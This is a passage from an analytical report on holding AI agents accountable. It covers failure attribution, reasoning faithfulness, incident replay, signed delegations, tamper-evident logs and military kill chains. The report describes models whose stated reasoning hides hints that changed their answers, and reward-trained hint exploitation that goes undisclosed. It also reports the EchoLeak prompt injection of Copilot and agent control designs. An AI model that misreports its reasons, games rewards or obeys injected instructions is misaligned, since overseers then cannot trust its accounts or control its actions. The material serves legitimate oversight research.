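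Stronger models also help. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other recent models on the logs with plain prompts. The best found the exact step in 52.4 per cent of the short logs and 39.3 per cent of the long ones. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1 per cent of the long logs. These percentages imply that there were only 28 long logs, so 39.3 per cent is 11 correct answers, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 24 to 58 per cent.

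A model's internal activations may also contain more information about the error than its answer does. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the activations of small open-weight models as they processed the logs. For one Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the probe picked the right step in 47.6 per cent of the short logs, compared with 14.3 per cent for the best prompt. To use this technique, an investigator needs access to a model's internals and a set of labelled failures for training the probe.

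Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, where Deng and colleagues found the right agent 85.4 per cent of the time and the exact step 80.3 per cent. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark consists of 12,326 runs that had succeeded but failed once a single controlled error was inserted. Because the cause of each failure is known, the labels are more reliable than expert opinion, but an inserted error is also easier to find. The same model, reading each whole run at once, found the exact step in 17.9 per cent of the natural failures and 69.7 per cent of the artificial ones. Real failures seldom consist of one clean mistake in an otherwise sound run, so 53 per cent is a better guide to what an investigator could expect.

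Tracing where information came from is also not enough to show who got it wrong. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents that had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that lie farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A map of who used whose output would show that the agent used the program's result, but not which of them was wrong. The same is true of the refused housing claim, where the payslips were correct but the summary of them contained an error.

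Guo and colleagues therefore check at each handoff whether the receiving agent used its source correctly. Adding these checks raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points, whereas the map alone gave mixed results. On three sets of logs, checking only the most relevant 13 to 23 per cent of handoffs worked at least as well as checking all of them. An investigator with little time could do the same.

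Software that identifies the right step about half the time cannot by itself meet the US Army's standard of proof for a finding, but it can suggest where an investigator might start reading. The investigator can then open the film table and see that the assistant left out an entry.

### Failures that belong to no single agent

In all these tests, the correct answer is one agent and one step, but many failures have other causes. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) analysed 150 logs closely and identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to verify the result. They then built a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated logs from seven frameworks for running agents.

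If the design is at fault, the person responsible may be whoever wrote the agents' instructions. Attribution software cannot identify that person, because it chooses among the steps in the log. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure, since causes often interact. The rule of choosing the earliest decisive error also suits debugging better than accountability. Applied to Kunduz, it might have selected the gunship's early take-off without a briefing and left out the ground commander.

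In other failures, each agent does its own task adequately but none checks the whole. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it, as when every bystander leaves an emergency to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it happens among AI agents.

Researchers asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice. The researchers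 compared the choice made by a single agent with that made by a team of one manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running on the same model.

The teams' software caught fewer cases. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share it caught was 59 percentage points lower, so it would miss 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that traded page views against misinformation, the gap ranged from 3 points for Mythos Preview to 17. An official could not have predicted these results by testing a model alone or a team on a different task.

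To find out why teams did worse, the researchers had another Claude model read the transcripts. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished software on real data, noticed the missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams. The gap was 4 points after the researchers controlled for these behaviours, which therefore statistically explain most of it.

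The explanation is plausible but not proven. Nobody assigned the behaviours at random, and the model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome. In the recommender task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. All the models came from one company.

In the sepsis task, having agents review each other's work did not consistently improve the teams' results, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with single agents either. The best remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work. This brought the teams back into the range of single agents on the sepsis task and nearly did so on the recommender task, except with Opus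 4.6, where a gap of 8 points remained.

A safety lead gives investigators a specific place in the log to look for a check, though it cannot answer for a problem as a commander must. Investigators can also ask the person who set up the team whether they appointed one and, if not, why.

### Whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones

An investigator who has found the step where an agent chose the wrong building may also be able to read the agent's written reasoning, since many models write out their reasoning before they answer and the log can store that text. Its usefulness depends on how faithfully it reflects the process that produced the choice.

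Nobody can look up a model's true reason for an answer, so researchers introduce a likely reason themselves. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and faithful reasoning should disclose it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these switches in which the reasoning discloses the hint.

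*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in 2025 Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint and measured rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Young repeated the test with somewhat more explicit hints on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The five kinds of hint that consist of text produced 10,276 switches. The overall rate was 69.7 per cent, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size made little difference.

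The result depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young's main measure used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A looser measure counted most reasoning that contained telltale words, such as "professor", as disclosure and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| What the hint told the model | Strict measure | Looser measure |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
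| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question's data gave this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| The answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row is the most worrying for a military headquarters. The models nearly always mentioned the professor's opinion, but in almost half the cases the judge did not find that their reasoning relied on it, although it had apparently changed their answer. An agent might similarly note that the commander considers a compound hostile, then present its own ranking of the compound as an independent assessment. Multiple-choice questions are very different from targeting, so the percentages will not be the same there. They may also be somewhat too low, because a model whose answer varies between two options can switch by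 chance and would then have no influence to disclose.

A log's usefulness also depends on whether it includes the agent's reasoning. Searching by keyword alone, Young found the hint mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An agency that stored only the letters and messages its agents sent would lose most of these disclosures.

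Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies, such as a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and supporting it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so. Training can also make reasoning less faithful. Young cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that when models learned through rewards to exploit hints, they disclosed this less than 2 per cent of the time.

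The models Young tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer commercial models could be better or worse. An investigator would have to test the model the agency used.

People misreport their reasons too, as the ground commander at Kunduz apparently did. Psychologists have long known that people can also be sincerely wrong about why they chose something. But investigators can give an agent the same file without the suspected influence and see whether its answer changes, which is impossible with a person.

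### Running the incident again

Such an experiment requires the agent as it was when it acted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses what investigators would need to reconstruct an incident, and most of it is lost unless someone saves it.

Randomness is the first obstacle to reproducing an agent's run. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software around it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely choice. Setting the temperature to zero and reusing the same seed, the number that starts the random generator, removes most of the variation. But some suppliers' services do not support a fixed seed, and small numerical differences between computers can still change a word, which early in a run may lead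 the agent to search a different database.

The model may also have changed. Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, against 39 per cent in the earlier study. The difference could be due to more explicit hints and different judging criteria, or to an update to the model behind the service Young used. A researcher could not tell which explanation was right, and neither could an investigator who had only the product's name.

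An agent's memory and outside sources also change. If the Pentagon ran Maven again on the Minab site, the database would presumably list the school correctly by now, and the error would not appear. The experts who labelled the failure logs needed to open the same websites as the agents. If a page had changed in the meantime, they could not have known what the agent had seen there.

Repeating an entire run exactly is therefore unrealistic in most cases. Repeating one step is much more practical because it requires only the exact model version, its settings and the step's complete input. An investigator could repeat the step a hundred times. If the agent chose the wrong building 60 times, testing should have exposed the problem, and whoever approved the system should have to explain why. If it did so once, testers could reasonably have missed it, though at the reported pace of 340 targets a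 day in Iran, even a 1% error rate would produce three or four errors daily.

The investigator could then remove one item from the input, such as the commander's remark, and run the step another hundred times. Comparing the two sets of runs would be a more reliable guide to what influenced the agent than its stated reasons. The runs would show only what the agent tends to do, so the investigator would still need the saved output to establish what it did that night.

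### What has to be kept

Ezell and colleagues want developers and the organisations that use agents to keep complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and the system's other components. The table lists their main recommendations alongside the obstacles to replay. The memory snapshot comes from the proposals on EU law.

| What may have changed | What to keep |
|---|---|
| Random choices | The output itself, the temperature and the seed |
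| The model | Its exact version, a log of changes, and access to that version |
| The orchestrator's code | The code, its standing instructions to the model, and its own log |
| The agent's memory | A dated snapshot |
| Outside data and tools | What each tool returned, the tool's version, and its state before and after |

The EchoLeak security flaw shows how little the public record usually contains. In 2025 researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal confidential data, a flaw Microsoft has since fixed. Public advisories describe what happened, but Ezell and colleagues could not determine whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a user's request or recognised it as an attack and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and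 the documentation of Microsoft's defences.

Small gaps in a log add up across a chain of agents. Suppose a case passes through ten handoffs and the log records each one correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the gaps are independent, the chance that the whole chain is intact is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

so nearly one case in five has at least one faulty link. Gaps may cluster, because one server failure can erase several messages at once. However they cluster, the chance of an intact chain stays between 80 and 98 per cent. To have 95 per cent of the chains intact with independent gaps, the log would have to record each handoff correctly about 99.5 per cent of the time. Software that copies every message automatically may well achieve this. The calculation also assumes that nobody alters the records afterwards, which is the problem that signed logs address.

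Unlike air crash investigators, those who investigate agents also have few earlier cases to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls the analysis of AI incidents "nascent". Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, catalogued 487 events involving agents because general databases rarely record how a failure happened. In 336 of these, an agent based on generative AI took some action, and 81 of those (24 per cent) caused actual harm. That percentage is a poor guide to the risk of using agents, because the catalogue includes many demonstrations by security researchers.

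Even a complete log is useless if someone deletes it before the inquiry starts. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both it and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements to store nothing unless the law required it. An agency that may have to answer for a decision years later therefore has to keep its own copy. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs longer wherever an incident would be more likely or more serious, even if nobody has reported one yet.

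Storage costs and privacy are legitimate reasons to delete records, but an agency may also want to avoid scrutiny. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some organisations benefit when nobody can hold them to account. If the law set a retention period before the agent went into service, the agency whose conduct the records might expose would not decide how long to keep them.

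## The proposal to build authority and records into agents

A fixed retention period stops an agency from deleting its logs early, but an altered log can mislead an inquiry as badly as a missing one. Even an accurate log does not establish that anyone had authority for what an agent did. Several research groups want to solve both problems in software. A named person would give the agent written authority, a program would check that authority before every action, and a log would record the result in a form that nobody could change without being detected.

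### The case for engineering it

People are often unsure of their own authority. The ground commander at Kunduz may not have known which rules applied that night, and the tax officer in *Pintarich* had the power to waive the interest but thought he needed a superior's approval. Software can look up the limits of a person's authority every time, even when everyone is busy or tired.

Agents are also easier to supervise than people in one respect. A language model acts only through its tools, so a single program that handles every tool call can block or record all of them. A ministry could not supervise its staff this way, because they can always act outside the system, for example by telephone.

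The best argument for the proposal is that it doesn't require anyone to trust the model. The model's stated reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer, and its answers may vary between runs, but a payment system with a limit of €5,000 will still block a larger payment. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a model that an attacker has tricked, which may attempt something harmful but can only use what its permissions let it reach.

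Governments are also well placed to adopt such a system. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that some of the infrastructure agents need is useful only if many organisations share it. For example, an agent's identity number is useless to a company that does not recognise it. But a ministry or an army can order all its units to use the same system.

### One purchase, step by step

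Suppose a procurement official wants an orchestrator to buy office equipment for up to €50,000.

The orchestrator first needs an identity. Chan and colleagues compare this identity to a car's licence plate, which a registry connects to a driver. It belongs to one instance of an agent, because two instances of the same model can behave differently. An instance is the model together with the memory, tools and history it has while working for one user. The responsible person's name does not have to be public, as long as an authorised body can find it.

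Next, the official signs a delegation, which in the design by South and colleagues is a small file called a token. It lists her login identity, the agent's identity, what the agent may do and when the permission expires. Software computes her signature from the token and a secret key that only she holds. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if a single character of the token changes. Unless someone has stolen her key, she cannot credibly claim later that she authorised only €20,000.

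The orchestrator gives a sub-agent the job of buying monitors, with a limit of €5,000. It signs a new credential that refers back to the official's delegation. Before any payment, the checking program verifies every signature in the chain and applies the tightest limit it finds:

limit = min(€50,000, €5,000) = €5,000

Permissions can therefore only narrow from one handoff to the next. If a malicious email tricked the orchestrator into authorizing the sub-agent to spend €80,000, its limit would still be €50,000, because the official's delegation is part of the chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that a model may choose which permissions to pass on, but the cryptography prevents it from passing on more than it has.

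The sub-agent then tries to order 28 monitors at €250 each, for a total of €7,000. The checking program compares the price with the limit and blocks the order. The sub-agent has no card details, so it cannot pay any other way. South and colleagues contrast this with the shortcut of pasting a card number into an agent's instructions and telling it to stay within budget, which works only as long as the model follows that instruction.

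The log now has three entries:

| Entry | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delegation | Official to orchestrator: office equipment, €50,000 in total, with an expiry date |
| 2 | Handoff | Orchestrator to sub-agent: monitors, €5,000, under entry 1 |
| 3 | Blocked order | Sub-agent proposed to spend €7,000; the limit was €5,000 |

The agency has bought nothing, so the official has little to explain except why she authorized software to spend the money. If the sub-agent had spent €4,900 on unneeded monitors, she would also have to answer for that purchase, because neither agent can be held accountable for it.

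If the check had failed and the order had gone through, whoever maintained the checking program would have to explain the fault, and the agency might still have to pay. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a deal can bind an organisation even if its representative had no power to make it, provided the other side reasonably believed the representative did. South and colleagues argue that verifiable delegations would reduce such disputes, because a supplier could check the limit before accepting the order.

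The orchestrator could also respond to the blocked order by issuing a new credential for €7,000, well within its own €50,000 limit. Narrowing therefore does not guarantee that a person reviews the increase. If the official wants to approve these increases herself, she has to say so in the delegation.

A limit on each agent also does not limit the total. If 11 sub-agents each had a credential for €5,000, every credential would be narrower than the official's, but together they would permit €55,000. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a protocol that deals with this by reserving money against both a per-transaction limit and an overall limit before it issues a single-use credential. The reservation has to come first because if two agents checked the balance at the same moment and paid afterwards, both could spend the last €5,000.

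### A log that reveals later edits

To make tampering visible, each entry in the log includes a hash, a short number that software computes from a longer text. The hash of each entry covers the new event and the hash of the entry before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new event, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the software joins the two pieces of text before hashing them.

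For example, a toy hash function could start with 1. For each entry, it would multiply the previous hash by 31, add the amount in euros, and keep the remainder after dividing by 997. Suppose the €7,000 order had gone through by mistake, and someone tried to hide this by raising the sub-agent's limit in entry 2 from €5,000 to €7,000.

| Entry | Original amount | Original hash | Amount after the edit | Correct hash after the edit |
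|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 181 | 50,000 | 181 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 641 | 7,000 | 647 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 949 | 7,000 | 138 |

If the forger changes only the amount, an auditor who recomputes the second hash gets 647 but finds 641 in the log. The forger could make the log consistent again by also replacing all the later hashes. But the last hash would then be 138, and anyone who had kept the original 949 would know the log had changed.

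Someone outside the agency therefore has to hold a signed copy of a recent hash, known as a checkpoint. If a ministry sent its auditors a checkpoint every night, it could rewrite only the current day's entries undetected. With the toy function, a forger could also choose an amount that gives the same hash, such as €5,997. Designers of real hash functions aim to make finding such a match impractical.

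An intact log may still be incomplete. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Law at the Speed of AI* that an unlogged action leaves no gap in the chain. Auditors would have to establish separately that the agent could act only through the checking program.

The log may also contain less than an investigator needs. In the system Blycha and colleagues propose, the standard record holds a hash of what the agent sent or received, and holds the content itself only if the parties have chosen to keep it. A hash can prove which payslip an agent read if somebody still has the payslip, but an investigator cannot rerun the step from the hash alone.

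### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, is the most ambitious proposal to build authority and records into agents. They argue that existing protocols can show that an agent has technical permission to access a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the power to authorise it. AULA would add an independent registry that links every agent to an identified person or organisation.

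Contracts and policies written in ordinary language would set the limits on each agent, with some clauses also expressed as code. Before each action, a program called the legal interlock would apply these limits and allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to the server that holds the agent's current legal status. When a person approved an escalated action, the interlock would execute exactly that action, so an agent could not get approval for one purchase and make another.

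AULA's rule on handoffs comes from an old principle of agency law that people who act for someone else may not pass on their authority without permission. An AI agent is not a legal agent, so the principle does not bind it, but Blycha and colleagues think the reason behind it applies even more strongly to software that can create sub-agents faster than anyone could review them. Under AULA, an agent may delegate only if its mandate allows this, and the mandate can also limit how many sub-agents it creates and how many levels deep they go. The registry lists each sub-agent as a child of its creator, so even one that exists for thirty seconds can be traced to a responsible person.

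Withdrawing an orchestrator's authority cancels every credential derived from it. However, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme called VERA, in which an agent shared by several departments keeps its access as long as at least one independent line of authority remains valid.

Blycha and colleagues list a broken chain of command among the main risks for armed forces. In their example, an orchestrator directs a swarm, and one member exceeds its authority or keeps acting after the orchestrator is lost. Each member would have its own credential, narrower than the orchestrator's, so its limits would still apply and its acts could still be traced to the commander.

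This preserves responsibility but does not restore command, because somebody still has to give the surviving members new orders. When an army loses an officer, the next in rank takes over. A commander could presumably do something similar by naming a second orchestrator in the mandate.

Part of the proposal would help to meet existing rules. Australia's defence policy requires an identifiable Accountable Officer for each AI-enabled function and documentation of every delegation. Signed delegations would be a straightforward way to comply. They would also supply the names called for in the US House committee's draft.

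### What exists and what is only specified

The basic components are in daily use. South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that let a calendar application read someone's flight bookings with their permission. Companies have begun to adapt such methods to agents. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's payment protocol records a customer's authorisation as a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction. NVIDIA has released OpenShell, open-source software that isolates an agent and routes its network connections through a supervising program. Together, these two functions provide much of what a complete log requires.

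Researchers have tested a few of the less familiar parts of the proposal. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) deals with cases like the OpenClaw incident, in which nobody could identify the operator of a harmful agent. An investigator gives the agent a distinctive piece of text, called a marker, and the company that supplies the agent searches its records for the account that received it. Simple markers worked almost perfectly when owners were not trying to hide. For owners who were trying to hide, the researchers used markers based on meaning, which survived paraphrasing. The method does not require anyone to register agents in advance.

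Blycha and colleagues also cite two Australian studies of "harnesses", which are fixed rules outside a model that control which sources it may rely on and send risky questions to a person. In one, Kereopa-Yorke and Praino scored about 12,600 answers from four leading models giving public-sector advice, and all four did better with the harness. In the other, a small model with a harness was better at refusing the right questions than any leading model without one.

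These results support the claim that rules outside a model can matter more than the choice of model. But Kereopa-Yorke and Praino excluded agents from their recommendations, and giving a citizen one answer is much simpler than managing a series of purchases. In the second study, a harness that treated every listed source as authoritative also made the model more vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in those sources, until the researchers added further checks.

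AULA has no results yet, though a simulation comparing it with existing controls is running at a supercomputing facility. The protocol for an agent to prove its authority to another organisation and the analysis of how an attacker might defeat the system both still lack detailed specifications. Blycha and colleagues call their statements that AULA prevents certain failures "design claims". They invite governments and companies to approach them for confidential commercial discussions, so they have an interest in AULA's adoption.

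The framework by South and colleagues is also a design. It would let users describe permissions in ordinary language, have a model translate them into formal rules, and ask the user to approve the result. They leave to later work the question of how reliably models can do this translation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that infrastructure for agents is less mature for detecting and remedying harm, which the fifth question requires.

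In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the body most likely to turn such designs into common practice, but its work is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) is a draft concept paper published for NIST in February. It proposes a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, leading to a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme for a conference session on 10 November, still lists public feedback and next steps as the subject. An agency that buys agents before the guide is published has to choose its own design, which may not fit the guide.

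### Valid authority for a bad decision

Suppose the sub-agent spends €4,900 on monitors from a supplier that charges twice the normal price. Every signature is valid and the amount is within the limit. The log correctly records who authorised the purchase and what the agent bought, but not whether buying from that supplier was sensible. Similarly, a strike like the one in Kabul could have flawless records of authority and still kill an aid worker by mistake.

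The authority built into an agent may itself be invalid. A junior minister who appeared to have the power to do so signed the order detaining Gerry Adams. If officials in 1973 had written software that treated the minister as authorised to sign, its check would have allowed the order, and its log would have accurately recorded a decision that was legally invalid.

Blycha and colleagues reply that the responsible person exercises judgement in advance, by writing the limits. They compare this to someone who sets the prices at which to buy and sell shares and is fairly held to the trades that follow. This is a good but partial answer. An inquiry could ask the official why she set a limit of €50,000 and did not require three quotations, and she could give real reasons, so the inquiry would no longer have to rely entirely on what a model wrote about its own choices.

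The reply is weaker for problems that nobody anticipated. Blycha and colleagues discuss an agent that runs an online business and misleads its customers about prices. A spending limit and a list of approved trading partners would not prevent this. They suggest that a second program, often another model, should assess such actions against a standard written in ordinary language, and that doubtful ones should go to a person. Both measures would catch some cases, but the assessment again depends on a model's judgement, and the human review depends on how carefully the person reads.

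On human approval, they concede that the architecture does not control how well a person evaluates a request. AULA would record who gave each approval and cap the rate of escalations, so that a flood of requests would reduce the agent's powers until someone had reviewed them. The cap is a sensible precaution, since South and colleagues warn that too many prompts can make approval nominal. But because each approval would be recorded by name, an officer who approved a bad action without reading the request would be clearly accountable for a decision they had not really made.

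### Law that resists encoding

Some law can be turned into code fairly easily. In 1986 Sergot and Kowalski expressed the British Nationality Act 1981 as a logic program. France's public finance administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that places each line of code beside the statutory text it implements. A lawyer who had checked Robodebt's averaging formula in this way would have found that no statutory text supported it.

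The rule of proportionality in the law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Excessive harm cannot be defined by a fixed number of deaths. Software could easily check a limit of five civilian deaths, but that limit would permit killing five people to destroy a parked lorry and forbid an attack that killed six to stop a missile aimed at a city.

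Supporters of built-in accountability mostly accept this. Annett and Giordano (2025), in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want military AI to produce an auditable archive of system functions, decision sequences and operators' inputs, with a "full accountability chain" from designers to commanders. But they hold that only human reasoning can assess proportionality, and argue that the delay caused by involving people allows more accurate discernment. Blycha and colleagues also leave proportionality to the commander and the legal officer.

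The software can make sure that the right people have decided. AULA includes a clause that allows an action only if separate systems, such as those of a commander and a legal officer, each approve it. The ancient Chinese state of Qin had a similar rule. To mobilise fifty or more armoured troops, a commander had to match his half of a bronze tally with the ruler's half, except in an emergency signalled by beacon fire.

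Such a clause would have been useful at Kunduz, where one officer's request was enough to open fire. It would prove that two officers had approved an attack. An investigator would still have to question them to find out whether they had weighed the harm to civilians, and their answers would be more useful if the system had recorded what each of them saw.

### Lost links

A commander cannot withdraw a drone's authority while the drone is out of contact. In a fictional exercise that Blycha and colleagues describe, a search-and-rescue drone flies over mountains where it is likely to lose contact. Before take-off it receives the mission's rules, which run on separate hardware inside the drone and block any manoeuvre that would break them. The drone sends its records when contact resumes. If contact does not resume, its authority ends at limits set in the mission plan. For a military mission,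 these limits could cover the area, the time period and the types of target.

This is a reasonable design, but someone has to decide how long the authority should last without contact. With a limit of six hours, a drone that loses contact just after take-off could continue for almost six hours after its commander tried to recall it, perhaps because civilians had entered the area. With a limit of ten minutes, an enemy could put the drone out of action by jamming its radio for eleven minutes. A short limit suits an armed drone better than one searching for an injured climber.

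Lost links can also leave gaps in the records. If the enemy shoots the drone down before it regains contact, the log of its last flight is probably lost with it. Investigators would know what the commander had authorised but not what the drone did.

### The price of narrow permissions

Organisations buy agents because they adapt to circumstances, and every limit makes them less able to do so. For example, the order for 28 monitors may have been a bargain. The captain could not have moved half her company from the bridge to the ford if her permissions had covered only the bridge.

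South and colleagues would limit an agent's resources more strictly than its tasks. They regard instructions in ordinary language as useful guidance but too ambiguous to be the only limit, whereas software can reliably enforce a list of databases, websites or accounts. Under this approach, the captain's superior would have given her a sector, a company and a supply of ammunition, and let her choose the method. She could then have moved to the ford, but she could also have chased the retreating enemy anywhere within the sector, which is the kind of mistake her superior most wanted to avoid. Wider limits restore initiative, but they leave more of the agent's conduct to the model.

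AULA would adjust the limits with experience. A learning program would analyze which escalated actions the responsible person approves and propose new clauses to cover them. It could tighten limits by itself, but only the person could widen them. This might work well for routine purchasing, where similar requests recur, but it would help less in a war, where the most important requests may have no precedent. Suddenly removing an agent's permission may also leave its owner in breach of a contract. Blycha and colleagues warn that badly drafted limits can cause more harm than they prevent.

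*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) suggests varying the degree of autonomy with the mission, requiring more human involvement when the risk is high and allowing more autonomy when time is short. Many military decisions are both risky and urgent, so commanders would have to decide in advance which consideration takes priority. The choice is easy for office equipment, where blocking a purchase means a few hours' delay or a slightly worse price. A headquarters under missile attack cannot wait for someone to approve an exception, so its commander will probably want to give an agent broad permissions in the situation where its mistakes would do the most damage.

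## The proposal to keep agents out of lethal decisions

Signed delegations and an intact log will do little to control what an agent does in the minutes after a commander under missile attack gives it broad permissions. Some philosophers and campaigners conclude that no engineering can make agents acceptable in decisions about whom to kill, and want armed forces to keep them out. Their opponents reply that commanders and governments remain answerable whatever software they use, and that refusing to use agents can also lead to deaths.

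### Davidovic's argument

The philosopher Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, makes a detailed case against some agents in the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. She is mainly concerned with data fusion, in which software combines drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture of the battlefield. Her argument has five steps:

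1. Armed forces want agents for this work because agents take initiative, interpret messy information, set their own sub-goals and remember earlier events.
2. An agent that does these things makes choices that officers and analysts would otherwise make, such as how much evidence is enough.
3. Those choices largely determine which target the force strikes.
4. Whatever purpose human judgement serves, it must at least be a key part of the explanation of why a strike happened.
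5. If the agent's choices explain the strike, the judgement of the person who approves it does not.

She concludes that armed forces cannot use agents this way and still meet the requirement for human judgement, which every current policy proposal for AI-enabled weapons includes in some form.

In one of her examples, an agent searching for a certain enemy vehicle gets only a weak match from its cameras. Its memory includes a recent case in which tree shade changed the colour of a similar vehicle, so it accepts the match or sends another sensor to check. The agent decides whether to consult a person, whereas in a conventional system developers set in advance the confidence level at which the software must do so. An officer who later sees the vehicle marked as hostile has not decided how much doubt to accept, even though the attacker has a legal duty to verify the target.

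The argument depends most on how much human judgement it requires. People want humans involved for different reasons, including safety, dignity and being able to say who was responsible, and they disagree about when the human should step in. Davidovic looks for a minimum standard that all these views need. Her test is whether a person's judgement is among the first things people would mention if asked why the force struck this target and not another.

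She considers three objections. One is that people exercise judgement when they build and test the agent. She replies that an agent that sets its own sub-goals and keeps adding to its memory can drift so far from what its developers and commander intended that their intentions no longer explain the result. Another is that people can monitor the agent while it works. She thinks nobody could follow so much processing in real time, so monitoring would need another AI system, which would do its own interpreting.

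Most officers would probably raise the third objection, that a human still makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with an analogy. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene of a murder and that the suspect owns the type of gun used, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. People would attribute the mistake to what the police officer left out, not to the prosecutor's decision to charge. An agent that selects what a commander sees is in the same position as the police officer.

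The argument is conceptual, and Davidovic acknowledged in April that it was unclear how far armed forces had gone with such agents. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose planned tasks resemble the ones she describes.

### Which uses she would exclude

Davidovic objects to a subset of agents, and only where the result may be lethal.

| Use | Her position |
|---|---|
| A language-model agent merges sensor data or analyses intelligence to identify targets | Unjustifiable now and for the foreseeable future |
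| A language-model agent manages a battle, for example by assigning sensors and weapons | The same |
| Object-recognition software helps a one-way attack drone identify its target | Human control can still reduce the risk |
| Data-fusion software follows a fixed sequence of steps | Outside this argument |
| Agents write code, build simulations or check procurement documents | Outside this argument, though she wants a clear answer on what people should do |

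She is therefore more permissive about some weapons than about software that never fires a weapon. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires senior reviews for autonomous weapons but not for a planning agent. Her argument would not clearly cover the Minab strike, because journalists have described Maven as following a fixed workflow.

In a summary for BABL AI, the company where she is chief ethics officer, Davidovic writes that a ban on these uses follows logically from her argument. But she considers a ban unrealistic because companies and armed forces are already building such systems. She instead proposes that governments stop treating human approval as a safeguard where it has no real effect, develop better tests, require controls that no language model has to interpret, and limit how far removed a person's judgement may be from the outcome.

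Her advice about human approval carries a risk, because governments that dislike binding rules might readily drop the requirement for a human and neglect the other three measures.

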